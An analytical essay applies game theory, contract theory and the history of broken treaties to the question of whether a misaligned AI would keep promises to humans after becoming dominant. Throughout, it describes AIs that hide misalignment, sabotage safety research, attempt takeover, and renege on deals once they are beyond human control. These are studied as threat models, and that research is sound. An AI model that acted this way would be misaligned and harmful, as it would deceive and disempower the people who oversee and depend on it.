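# Agreements an AI Would Still Want to Keep After Becoming Dominant

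## Why a promise made by a weak AI is tested when it becomes strong

Humans might one day make agreements with AI systems they can still shut down, offering an AI freedom, resources or trust in return for a promise. The idea usually comes up for misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, because such an AI might do things in exchange for something it wants that it would not do out of shared values. Most of the practical worry so far concerns the human side of the agreement. *Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research for paying misaligned AIs to cooperate, treats the credibility of human promises as the main bottleneck.

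The AI's own promise raises a different problem, which becomes severe if the AI later becomes dominant. An AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, is dominant once no human institution can punish or stop it. It can then renege (break the agreement without the other party's consent), and humans have no remedy. It keeps any part of the agreement only if it prefers to. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it at every stage without an outside enforcer. The question is which terms, if any, would be self-enforcing for a dominant AI.

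### The order of events

If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes the hard case. A young AI has no interest in human preferences, but humans could still shut it down. They let it grow into a superintelligence, and it promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful. Four things then happen in order:

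1. The two sides agree. Each still has something the other wants.
2. Humans perform. They free the AI, or stop restricting its growth.
3. The AI becomes dominant, perhaps as a direct result of the previous step.
4. The AI's own performance falls due.

Humans hand over what they are bargaining with at the second step, but they don't receive what they were promised in return until the fourth. By then they cannot take back what they gave. A supplier who delivers before the customer pays is in a similar position, but the supplier can go to court or refuse the next order.

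Redwood Research's proposal avoids much of this by having the AI act first. In its central example, the AI reveals its misalignment, stops sabotaging safety research and reports the security holes it knows about. Humans pay some of the money as they verify the work and hold most of it in escrow until they can judge the AI's conduct properly. The proposal covers only AIs with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Even these AIs must promise some things that nobody can check at the time, such as not attempting a takeover. Redwood Research is optimistic because the pending payment gives the AI a stake in a future that humans control. A dominant AI has no such stake, and Redwood Research expects powerful AIs whose wants grow with the resources available to ignore the offer and try to take over.

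### Why a shift in power undermines agreements

Political scientists worked out the underlying logic while studying war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argued that because war is destructive, there is always some division of the disputed goods that both sides would prefer to fighting. Rational states sometimes fail to settle on one, he argued, partly because a state may be unable to bind itself to a settlement it would later want to break.

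His model of preventive war has a rising state and a declining one. Let w₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now, and w₂ its higher chance from the next period onwards. Let k be the cost of war to the declining state. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, gives the weight a state puts on the next period relative to the present one. Once the rising state is strong, it will demand the most that its rival would concede without fighting. Both sides can see this coming. To buy peace in the meantime, the rising state can offer everything there is to divide today, but it cannot credibly offer restraint tomorrow. The declining state does better by attacking at once whenever

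δw₂ − w₁ > k(1 − δ)².

Fearon points out that the declining state in this model does not fear a later attack. It fears the peace it will have to accept. Nor does it misjudge its rival, since each side understands the other's motives perfectly and those motives never change. The distrust comes from the situation. Applied to an AI, this means that the promise can be in trouble even if the AI tells no lies when it makes it and wants exactly the same things afterwards. Its options have changed. (The states in the model place no value on keeping their word as such, so the result leaves open what an agent who did would do.)

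Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the argument and put a ceiling on what a rising party can credibly promise. Suppose there is one unit of goods to divide in each period. Let T be the value of all the units from the next period onwards, as seen from that period, and M the part of T that the rising party could secure by force once it is strong. Since it will never settle for less than M, the most it can credibly offer today is

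1 + δ(T − M).

If the other side can get more than this by fighting now, it fights. In the simplest version, where states are patient and war destroys a fraction d of the goods, this happens when the rival's chance of victory is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the goods, it becomes worth fighting when the rival's chance of victory is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

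The ceiling is very low for a party that will soon be dominant. If it will be able to take everything without loss, M equals T, the second term is zero, and it can credibly promise only what it can hand over today. A weak AI owns little apart from its own work, which is what Redwood Research proposes to buy.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He expects the balance of power to shift for three reasons: AI performance improves predictably with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement. The last two could make the shift fast as well as large, which would leave the declining side less time to find allies or reach a compromise.

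Goldstein also takes up Fearon's problem of bargains that themselves shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns feared Stalin would use his stronger position to press for more. Goldstein sees the same problem in two things an AI is likely to ask for: permission to improve itself and removal of its off-switch. Any concession on either makes the AI stronger in the next negotiation. In the four-step sequence above, the power shift may simply be the humans carrying out their side of the deal.

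Powell reports Fearon's later result that if each small concession of this kind shifts the odds of victory only slightly, the two sides never fight. The weaker side can still lose a great deal without a fight, because in that equilibrium the stronger side's demands always leave the weaker side indifferent between conceding and fighting.

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because bargaining models don't apply when one side is far more powerful, as people are when they step on ant-hills. His argument therefore applies to making the agreement and to deciding whether to free the AI, but not to keeping the promise, because by the time it comes due a dominant AI no longer needs to bargain.

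### Treaties with Native American nations

*If Anyone Builds It* relies on the historical case of the treaties that colonial powers and the United States made with Native American nations. Repeated dealings can keep people honest because someone who cheats today may suffer for it later, but in the last round there is no later penalty to fear. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the Europeans who drove tribes off treaty land were, from their own point of view, playing the last round, because the tribes could no longer retaliate and the damage to the Europeans' reputation elsewhere evidently did not deter them.

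According to Plains Humanities, a University of Nebraska–Lincoln site, the colonising powers made early treaties with the Indians because neither power could defeat them militarily. After 1812 the population balance shifted towards European Americans, who used treaties to acquire land, often obtaining consent only through fraud and duress. The site's examples include the Lakotas' surrender of the Black Hills in 1877.

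Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, summarised his study of around 600 treaties from 1784 to 1911. He compared their wording by computer and scored each one for harshness. The terms turned against the tribes in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. The constitutional change of 1871, which took treaty negotiation away from the President, made little difference. Spirling concludes that particular institutions matter little to the weaker party when the other side is overwhelmingly powerful.

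His data fit Fearon's picture of a rising state that demands more at each new settlement, but they cover the terms of new treaties and do not measure how often the government broke old ones. Demanding new terms and breaking old ones are hard to separate in this history. According to an EBSCO reference article, European Americans tended to see treaties as temporary and open to alteration and renegotiation. Strictly, renegotiating means replacing the terms with new ones that both parties accept, but the Black Hills case shows that acceptance can mean very little. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if it never reaches a point where all parties would prefer to replace its remaining terms. This property offers no protection against a party that does not need the others' agreement.

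Some breaches happened because the stronger party's leaders wanted to honour the treaty but could not make their own people comply. According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, George Washington feared a war with the tribes and ordered General Josiah Harmar to remove Americans who had settled on treaty-guaranteed land. Harmar evicted them, but more settlers kept coming. A dominant AI that acts as one agent could not blame a breach on this problem.

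*If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges in a footnote that in certain cases a European faction mostly kept its agreement with a tribe, and that some of those tribes still exist. It adds that many rulers have generously rewarded even foreign supporters. When Congress ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871, it agreed to honour the approximately 368 treaties already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. That pledge doesn't show that Congress went on to honour them. EBSCO's article notes that the treaties stayed valid unless Congress explicitly abrogated or changed them, so the stronger party could decide how long to keep them.

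So dominance alone does not determine whether a promise is kept, at least among humans. How much the kept treaties should reassure anyone about AI depends on why people kept them. If they did so out of a sense of honour, or because a legislature felt bound by its own past acts, an AI might have no equivalent reason.

### A running example

For example, an AI under human control might expect 5% of all future resources if it makes no deal. It offers humans 10% in exchange for its freedom. Once freed, it has 90% if it keeps its promise and 100% if it doesn't. Its returns are linear, which means that each unit of resources is worth the same to it no matter how many it already has.

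If the AI keeps the agreement after becoming dominant, it gets 90%. That is 85 points more than the 5% it would have had if the agreement had never been made (the no-deal baseline), but 10 points less than the 100% it can now get by breaking it (the breaking baseline).

The AI signs because of the 85 points, and it would gain from promising any share below 95%. But by the due date it already has its freedom whether or not it hands over the share, so the 85 points count equally toward both choices and cancel out. If the AI cares only about resources, and breaking the promise does it no harm later, it should hand over nothing, whether it promised 10% or 1%.

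Humans might consider giving up 90% of the future if their prospects were otherwise dismal. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical lab whose reckless competitor is two months away from a superintelligence that would wipe out humanity and destroy the lab's AI as well. Both humans and the lab's AI would then have much to gain from a deal. Humans who counted only expected resources, and who put their prospects without a deal at 1%, would gain by accepting if they thought the AI more than 10% likely to give them the promised 10%.

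If humans expect the AI to renege, however, they refuse, and the AI gets 5% instead of 90% because it couldn't make a believable promise. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, analyzes this loss formally. In his two-period model, humans can halt the transition to a more capable, independent AI, and they do so whenever the later agreement would leave them worse off than the present one. Sometimes a different later division would have been better for both sides than halting. In those cases, humans would never halt if the AI could commit in the first period to a share for the second. Mohseni cautions that a commitment device has to bind an AI that may later be smart enough to evade enforcement, and that its terms are also bargained over, so they reflect the balance of power at the time. He concludes that such devices are most likely to work if built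 while humans still have leverage.

### The keeping condition

The comparison at the due date fits in one line. The AI keeps its terms if

c ≤ b + p + v,

with all four quantities in the same units, here points of future resources:

- c is the cost of performing, or what the AI would save by breaking. In the example it is 10.
- b is the future gains that the AI would lose by breaking, such as profitable trade with humans.
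- p is the penalty that others can still impose. Humans can impose none on a dominant AI, by definition, so any penalty has to come from elsewhere, for instance from rival AIs.
- v is the value the AI itself places on keeping its terms.

The terms on the right are added together, so no single term has to be as large as the promised share. Suppose the AI expects to lose 4 points of trade by breaking its promise, puts a value of 5 on keeping its word, and can't be punished. It will break a promise of 10% and keep a promise of 9%. The condition doesn't include the no-deal baseline, so if something like gratitude for the 85 points is to make the AI keep its promise, it has to be counted in v.

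*If Anyone Builds It* in effect sets the whole right-hand side to zero. Nobody can punish a superintelligence and it has nothing further to gain from humans, so b and p are zero. The case against v is more speculative. On this account, humans have a sense of honour because a general distaste for cheating evolved more easily than a tendency to keep only the promises that serve one's reputation, and AI training is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. The mature AI may also not feel bound by promises its younger self made, much as most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at the age of four. These are reasons to expect a small v, but they do not show that v is exactly zero, and the difference matters when c is small.

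Economic models treat b and p as running out in stages. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength do not guarantee catastrophe, and looks for the conditions under which humans avoid it. It begins with humans who can impose credible sanctions on a superintelligence, then removes the sanctions but leaves rival superintelligences competing for human output. Next it removes the rivals, and finally it considers a superintelligence with no long-term stake in humanity's future.

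Mohseni's model contains a similar condition. If the AI does not care about humans, they can stay as well off as they were before AI only if two fractions of the AI's output add up to more than the share of resources they need for it: the fraction that depends on human cooperation, and the loss humans can impose if bargaining fails, measured against that output. If humans need a tenth of all resources, the two must add up to more than a tenth. Mohseni assumes without proof that both fall as AI becomes more capable. Humans would then depend more on the AI's care for their welfare, which overlaps with v but is not the same thing. An AI could value keeping its word without caring about the people it made the promise to, and a benevolent AI could decide that the old terms are a poor way to help them.

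The condition describes an agent that compares the options it has on the due date. Under some decision theories, the agent should instead decide in whatever way would have served it best from the beginning, and the 85 points might then count after all.

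## What renegotiation-proof means, and what it leaves out

The keeping condition describes an AI that decides on its own whether to keep its terms. Agreements can also end by consent, when circumstances change and both sides replace remaining terms that no longer suit anybody. People who expect this may ignore the original terms from the start. A renegotiation-proof agreement removes this danger, but it rules out only changes that both sides want.

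### Contracts that both sides would rather change

*Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) gives the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have already studied, and everyone would be happier to cancel the test. But pupils who expect it to be cancelled may not study.

Incentive pay has the same weakness. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1988) studies an employer who cannot observe how hard a worker tries, so pays by results. Suppose hard work makes a good result 75% likely, slack work makes it 25% likely, and working hard lowers the worker's wellbeing by 1 unit. The employer can make hard work just worthwhile for her by offering pay worth 1.5 units after a good result and −0.5 after a bad one. Once she has done the work,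 but before anyone knows the result, the gap between the two payments only exposes her to risk. She would accept a fixed payment worth 1 unit instead, and because she dislikes risk, this costs the employer less on average. But if she expects the swap, she can slack off and collect the fixed payment anyway.

In both examples, the change is a Pareto improvement when it is made, but anticipating it does damage beforehand. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that if the parties can write terms for every contingency, the chance to renegotiate can only hurt them, because they could have put any helpful revision into the original contract. The renegotiation-proofness principle rests on similar reasoning. If two parties would sign one contract and later replace it, they could reach the same outcome by including the replacement terms from the start. Fudenberg and Tirole find that, in their model, any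 optimal contract is equivalent to a renegotiation-proof one. So if the parties can't stop themselves from renegotiating, they lose nothing more by choosing a contract that neither will want to change. However, it is a strong assumption that humans and a young AI dividing up the far future could write terms for every contingency.

The parties might try to forbid changes instead. Courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses, according to Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*. They cite a 1919 case in which Justice Cardozo wrote that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it", and that a clause forbidding changes can be changed like any other. Dewatripont and Maskin consider a promise to forfeit a large sum to an outsider if the parties renegotiate, but the parties can bribe the outsider to waive the payment. A long-term contract doesn't help much either if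 the parties remain free to rewrite it. Hart and Tirole, in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), found that for the sale of a durable good, the best contract of this kind is closely related to the outcome when the seller cannot commit to future prices at all.

Attar and colleagues credit Bolton's *Renegotiation and the dynamics of contract design* (1990) with the point that the best defence against renegotiation is private information at the time someone might propose it. Their own solution creates that information with a coin toss. If the employer proposes new terms, the worker can privately ask for a toss that makes her old terms either better or worse. She accepts the new offer only if the toss went against her. If it went in her favour, the employer has to honour the improved old terms. Any new offer therefore costs him more than it is worth, so he makes none. In theory,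 this gives the parties everything they could have gained by committing never to renegotiate. It works because the old contract stays in force until both agree to replace it.

### Punishments that both sides would cancel

The same objection applies to threats. Suppose humans tell an AI that if it skips a safety report, they will delete a project both sides value. Once the AI has skipped one, both sides would prefer to keep the project, so an AI that foresees this has little reason to file the report.

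Game theorists study the problem in games that the same players repeat with no known end. Suppose an AI that is not yet dominant deals with a group of humans every month. Each side either cooperates or defects, with these payoffs (the AI's first):

| | Humans cooperate | Humans defect |
|---|---|---|
| **AI cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **AI defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better this month by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

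A familiar way to sustain cooperation is to threaten permanent mutual defection after anyone cheats. A cheater gains 1 this month (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 in every later month (1 instead of 2). With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so the threat deters cheating if δ is at least 1/2. Neither side would abandon the punishment on its own, since cooperating with a defector yields 0 instead of 1. The plan is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that after every possible history, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

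Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubted that players who can talk to each other would carry out this threat. After the AI cheats, the plan gives each side 1 a month for ever, instead of the 2 each was getting before. Either side could suggest overlooking the incident. If they believe that cooperation is sustainable, one past offence is no reason to give it up. But an AI that expects forgiveness will cheat, so the cooperation was never secure.

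They turned this objection into a test. A continuation of a plan is what the plan prescribes from some date onwards, given what has happened so far. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is better for both players than another. A plan that uses permanent mutual defection as a punishment fails this test because it has one continuation worth 1 to each side and another worth 2 to each side. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* and called it internal consistency.

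The test is weak because it only compares parts of a single plan. Ray (2006) points out in his lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, that defecting every month, whatever happens, passes it. That plan has only one continuation, worth 1 to each side, so it contains nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and none of its continuations is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Every repeated game of the kind they study has an equilibrium that passes the weak test, but some have none that passes the strong one.

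### A penance that nobody would waive

Ray gives his students the payoffs in the table and asks for a weakly renegotiation-proof plan that never uses mutual defection. Farrell and Maskin's method of punishment supplies one, in which the offender does a month's penance:

1. Both sides cooperate until one of them cheats.
2. The following month, the cheater cooperates while the victim defects.
3. If the cheater goes through with this, both return to cooperation. If it refuses, it owes the penance again the next month.
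4. A victim who fails to defect when it should becomes the one who owes penance.

If the AI cheats, it gains 1 this month but gets 0 instead of 2 next month. Cheating is not worthwhile if 1 ≤ 2δ, that is, if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. The same condition applies to refusing the penance, which gives the AI 1 instead of 0 this month but 0 instead of 2 next month. The victim has no reason to deviate during the penance, because it already gets 3, the most anyone can get in a month. So if δ is at least 1/2, neither side gains by departing from the plan.

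The two sides would not agree to skip the penance. Averaged over all future months, with each month weighted by the discount factor, the penance is worth 2δ to the cheater and 3 − δ to the victim. For δ = 0.9, that is 1.8 and 2.1. If the AI cheated, it would prefer to be forgiven and get 2, but the humans would refuse because they would drop from 2.1 to 2. The plan passes the weak test because each side prefers a different continuation. It also passes the strong test, since no mix of the four outcomes in the table would give the victim at least as much and the cheater more.

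The penance can be as severe for the cheater as permanent mutual defection. At δ = 1/2, the cheater expects an average payoff of 1 under either punishment, but the victim expects 2.5 under the penance and 1 under mutual defection.

This result surprised people in the field because Farrell had conjectured in 1983 that only endless mutual defection would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986) showed that if players are patient enough, renegotiation rules out none of the outcomes that ordinary threats can sustain, because the victim can always profit from carrying out the punishment.

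Other games are less forgiving. Farrell and Maskin give a general condition for two patient players to sustain an agreement worth v₁ and v₂ to them. For each player i who might cheat, there must be a pair of actions that leaves i with less than vᵢ, even if i makes the best of the situation, and gives the other player j at least vⱼ. (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found an error in the proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. The penance above doesn't depend on the general proof, since the arithmetic checks it directly.)

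Such punishments can be hard to find in price-fixing. If one member of a cartel undercuts the others, they usually respond with a price war, which hurts every firm. Safronov (2025) notes in *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that the firms may then return to cooperation too soon, in effect forgiving the cheater. In Farrell and Maskin's version with two firms, a cartel that earns the full monopoly profit survives only if each firm gets at least about 32% of it. Without renegotiation, a patient firm would accept any positive share. Farrell and Maskin also describe a variant of stone-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they pick the same thing. Taking turns to win would give each player an average of 1/2, but no agreement to do so survives renegotiation, so each gets only the average of 1/3 that comes from choosing at random.

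So for an AI that humans still control, the penalty should harm the AI more than it harms humans. Shutting down a useful system is like a price war, because humans lose its work. Having it work for a period without the agreed reward is more like the penance.

Economists disagree about how strict the test for renegotiation-proofness should be. Pearce, in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, allows a plan to include a punishment that is bad for both sides, unless some rival plan would be better for both even at its own worst point. De Marzo, whose work Farrell and Maskin summarise, assumes that the original agreement keeps some force as a social norm, so any player can insist on going back to it, and patient players can then sustain much more. But it is hard to see how humans could insist that a dominant AI go back to the original agreement.

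### Renegotiating takes two parties and reneging takes one

Farrell and Maskin state that renegotiation in their model requires every player's consent. Contract theorists usually assume that a court will enforce the old terms until the parties agree on new ones, and the coin-toss contract depends on that assumption. Attar and colleagues explain that a separate branch of the literature covers contracts that one party can void alone.

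The running example shows that the two problems are largely separate. One side can get a larger share only if the other gets a smaller one, so no replacement for the promised 10% could be better for both. The promise is therefore renegotiation-proof at every date, but a dominant AI may still break it.

The definition for repeated games is stricter, because a weakly renegotiation-proof plan must also be subgame-perfect. Neither side gains by departing from such a plan alone, so it is self-enforcing while the payoffs stay the same. But becoming dominant changes the payoffs. In the monthly game, the AI's payoff when both sides defect, x, starts at 1 and rises as the AI grows stronger, because human defection hurts it less. An AI that owes penance then gains x by refusing it and still loses 2 the following month, so the penance works only while x is at most 2δ. For δ = 0.9, it stops working once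 x exceeds 1.8. Once x passes 2, no punishment can hold the AI to steady cooperation, because it does better by defecting for ever.

Humans could respond by offering more. Suppose both sides cooperate in some months, and in the rest humans cooperate while the AI defects, so that it gets 3 and they get 0. For the AI to average at least x, the share of months when both cooperate can be at most 3 − x. Humans then average at most 6 − 2x, which is 1 when x is 2.5 and 0.2 when x is 2.9. When x reaches 3, the AI can take by force everything it could get by agreement, and the terms leave humans with nothing.

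Terms for a future dominant AI therefore have to be self-enforcing at every date, including after it becomes dominant. It isn't enough for the agreement to benefit the AI overall. *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2015) describes a seller who is tempted by a "take-the-money-and-run" strategy of trading at high prices early on and then breaching the contract. In the paper's model, the parties are restrained by legal remedies for breach and by the threat of ending the relationship. Only that threat could restrain a dominant AI, and only if the AI still has something to gain from humans.

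### How terms drift toward the stronger side

Economists have studied contracts that must hold without a court to enforce them. Thomas and Worrall (1988) analysed long-term wage contracts between a firm and a worker, either of whom can leave freely and trade at the market wage, which varies at random. The worker dislikes risk and so wants a steadier wage than the market offers, while the firm is indifferent to risk. In the best self-enforcing contract, each market wage has a range of contract wages around it at which neither side would leave. The contract wage stays the same while it is inside the range for the current market wage, and otherwise moves just far enough to get back in.

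The figures here are invented, but they show how the rule works:

| Market wage | Range that both sides would keep | Contract wage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 to 22 | 18 |
| 14 | 12 to 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 7 to 11 | 11 |
| 14 | 12 to 16 | 12 |
| 20 | 17 to 22 | 17 |

The worker's wage starts at 18 at the top of the table. As the market wage falls, the firm can hire more cheaply elsewhere, so the contract wage also falls, but by less. When the market recovers, the worker could leave for better pay, so her wage rises again by the smallest amount that keeps her. At each step, the terms shift in favor of the side whose outside option has improved.

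An AI with linear returns resembles the firm because it is indifferent to risk. Humans resemble the worker if they have diminishing returns and so care a great deal about avoiding the worst outcomes. The AI's rise to dominance is like a fall in the market wage, because the AI needs fewer and fewer resources to replace what humans provide. On this analogy, what humans receive would fall gradually, and it would always be a little more than the AI needed to give them for their contribution at the time.

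The analogy breaks down because dominance is a lasting change. The firm pays 11 when the market wage is 8 because it expects times when the market wage will be high and the worker will stay for less than that. *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007) describes risk sharing as the dominant motive in models of this kind, and risk sharing requires two parties who might each need the other's help in future. If the market wage fell to 8 for good, the firm would have no reason to pay more than 8, and the worker would not accept less. Similarly, once the AI's dominance is complete, the terms drift all the way to what it would pay for the human contribution without an agreement, which may be nothing.

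The drift could stop earlier if the AI dislikes breaking its word. The AI in the earlier example has 4 points of trade to lose and values keeping its word at 5, so its limit is 9%.

This makes it risky to ask for more than the limit. If the AI has promised humans 10%, it would rather break the promise than keep it, and humans know this. It can then offer them 1% to release it from the promise, and they will probably accept because their alternative is nothing. The AI has kept the trade and broken no promise, since humans consented to the change, but they end up with only 1%. If it had promised 9%, it would have preferred to keep the promise, and humans who knew this could have turned down the 1%. A smaller promise can therefore leave them with much more. A clause that automatically lowers the share to the most the AI would still honor might achieve the same result, but the AI would have an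 incentive to understate its limit.

Renegotiation by consent can also lower the AI's limit. The 4 points of lost trade deter the AI only if humans would really refuse to deal with it after it broke its word. If they benefit from the trade too, refusing would hurt both sides, like the price war, and the AI can expect them to relent. Its limit would then fall from 9% to 5%. The problem is worse when many humans are involved. Farrell and Maskin warn that with more than two players, smaller groups may make their own bargains. Here, a few humans could resume trade even if most wanted to hold out.

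A more credible response, based on the penance, would be for humans to resume trade only after the AI has compensated them. They would have a reason to insist on compensation, because they would be worse off if they waived it. But an AI that expects to gain 4 points from the trade will pay no more than 4 points to resume it.

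## Deals that are good for both sides before the outcome is known, and after

Two parties can both benefit from signing an agreement that one of them later regrets. Suppose two neighbours agree that if one's house burns down, the other will pay half the cost of rebuilding. Both are glad of the protection. After a fire, the neighbour whose house is still standing has to pay, and would have been richer without the agreement.

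A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The neighbours' agreement is a Pareto improvement ex ante (judged before anyone knows whose house will burn) but not ex post (judged after the fire). A dominant AI already knows the outcome when it decides whether to keep its promise, so terms that are good for it only ex ante explain why it would sign the agreement but not why it would keep it.

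### What sharing costs the winner

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a larger example. The essay is from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In its scenario, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and both know that one of them will soon become strong enough to take almost everything. Each has a 50% chance of winning. The winner will have 10,000 units and the loser will have 1. Their utility is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. Utility is 0 for 1 unit, 1 for 10 units, 2 for 100 units, and 4 for 10,000 units.

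Without an agreement, each side expects a utility of 2, halfway between 0 and 4. A guaranteed 100 units would also give it 2, so the gamble is worth only 100 units to each side. If they agree to share equally whoever wins, each gets 5,000. The effect on each side's utility depends on when it does the sum:

| | No agreement | Equal sharing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Either side, before the outcome** | 2.00 | 3.70 | +1.70 |
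| **The loser, afterwards** | 0.00 | 3.70 | +3.70 |
| **The winner, afterwards** | 4.00 | 3.70 | −0.30 |

The winner gives up half of everything, but with logarithmic utility this lowers its utility by only 0.30, the same loss as going from 10 units to 5. That 0.30 is c in the keeping condition. The condition does not include the 1.70 that each side expected to gain from signing, just as it does not include the 85 points in the running example.

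Any other division of the 10,000 units would also have this problem, since the winner could have had all of them. But the size of the winner's loss depends heavily on the terms. If the winner owes the loser only 100 units, it keeps 9,900 and loses about 0.004 of utility, roughly a seventieth of what it loses under equal sharing. Before the outcome is known, each side still gains about 1.00 from the deal, nearly 60% of the gain from equal sharing, because the first few units matter most to a loser who would otherwise have almost nothing.

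### Why the surplus shrinks

Let p be the probability that the United States wins. Its gamble is then worth 10⁴ᵖ units to it, and China's is worth 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. Forethought defines the surplus from a deal as what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to match its gamble:

S(p) = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
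|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

As the odds become lopsided, the favourite demands thousands of units more, while the least the underdog will accept can fall by less than 100. Both sides would accept an equal split only if p is between about 8% and 92%. As p approaches 100%, the surplus disappears.

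Forethought concludes that rivals should make such deals as early as possible. Suppose the odds are even today, and tomorrow's news will move them to 90–10 one way or the other. The surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016. More generally, S(p) is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so the expected surplus after news arrives is never higher than the surplus now. A side that is already ahead may prefer to hold out, but the underdog can offer it a larger share of today's surplus for signing now.

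The deals with the largest surplus can also be the ones the winner most wants to escape. At even odds, both sides would accept terms that leave the winner 5,000 units worse off. With a 99% chance of winning, the United States would accept a loss of at most about 880 units. Forethought recognises this problem and discusses ways of enforcing a deal between great powers.

Forethought also distinguishes regretting how a deal turned out from discovering that one reasoned poorly when making it. A winner that has to share can't claim it made a mistake if it understood the gamble when it signed. A young AI might have a better claim if it gave up things whose value it could not yet understand.

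### Replacing one of the states with an AI

Forethought's example is about two states, and it applies to an AI and humanity only under assumptions that may be false. The most important is that the AI has logarithmic utility. If it does, and it has a 5% chance of taking everything, its gamble is worth only about 1.6 units out of 10,000 to it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* similarly argues that misaligned AIs that are risk-averse enough wouldn't be drawn to a rebellion that might fail, so payments of around 10 cents a day might be enough to make them cooperate.

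Aversion to risk gives an AI a reason to accept a deal only while it could still lose. Once it is dominant, it no longer has to choose between a guaranteed share and a gamble. It can have everything for certain, so its aversion to risk gives it no reason to settle for less.

An AI with linear returns would value a 50% chance of 10,000 units at 5,000, so it would gain nothing from an equal split. It could still make a deal with humans who have logarithmic utility, because they would accept anything above 100 units for the same chance. It could also sell them insurance. In another of Forethought's examples, two people will each own half of a total that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. One has linear returns and the other has logarithmic utility. The person with logarithmic utility pays the other 30 units if the total is 200 and receives 8 if it is 20. This raises the linear person's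 expected holdings from 55 units to 66. It also improves the other person's prospects from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to the equivalent of 35.5.

But suppose the insurer is an AI that becomes dominant. It will accept the 30 units if the total is large and refuse to pay the 8 if the total is small. The humans end up with either 70 or 10, which is only as good for them as a guaranteed 26.5 and worse than having no insurance.

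The agreement to share 10,000 units equally carries the same danger. If humans would keep their side of it after winning but the AI would not, humans would have a utility of 3.70 if they won and 0 if they lost. Their average would be 1.85, which is worse than the 2 they would expect with no agreement. But humans would still gain from signing if they thought the AI was more than about 8% likely to share, because going from 1 unit to 5,000 matters about twelve times as much to them as going from 10,000 to 5,000.

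Another difference is that Forethought assumes the agreement doesn't affect the states' odds of winning. When humans free an AI in return for a promise, they change the odds, and so remove the uncertainty that would have made sharing attractive to the AI.

### When the parties disagree about the future

None of Forethought's deals requires the parties to disagree about the odds. If they do disagree, they can also gain by betting.

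Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties who jointly build a machine to act for both of them. They want its policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. If the parties have the same beliefs, a result by the economist John Harsanyi applies. The machine should add up their utilities using a fixed weight for each party, and choose whatever makes the total as large as possible. Critch proved that fixed weights are not good enough when beliefs differ. At every step, the machine should instead choose the action that maximises

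w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the parties' starting weights. P₁ is the probability that the first party's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given what it did. E₁ is the utility the first party would now expect from the action. P₂ and E₂ are the same quantities for the second party. So the machine judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and gives more weight over time to whoever predicted its observations better.

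The proof treats the starting weights as probabilities. In the imagined situation, a coin toss with those probabilities has decided whether the first party's picture of the world is true or the second's, and the machine should serve whichever party is right. The best policy for this situation is also Pareto-optimal for the real one. As evidence comes in, the machine updates the probability that each party is right in the ordinary way, and uses these probabilities as the weights.

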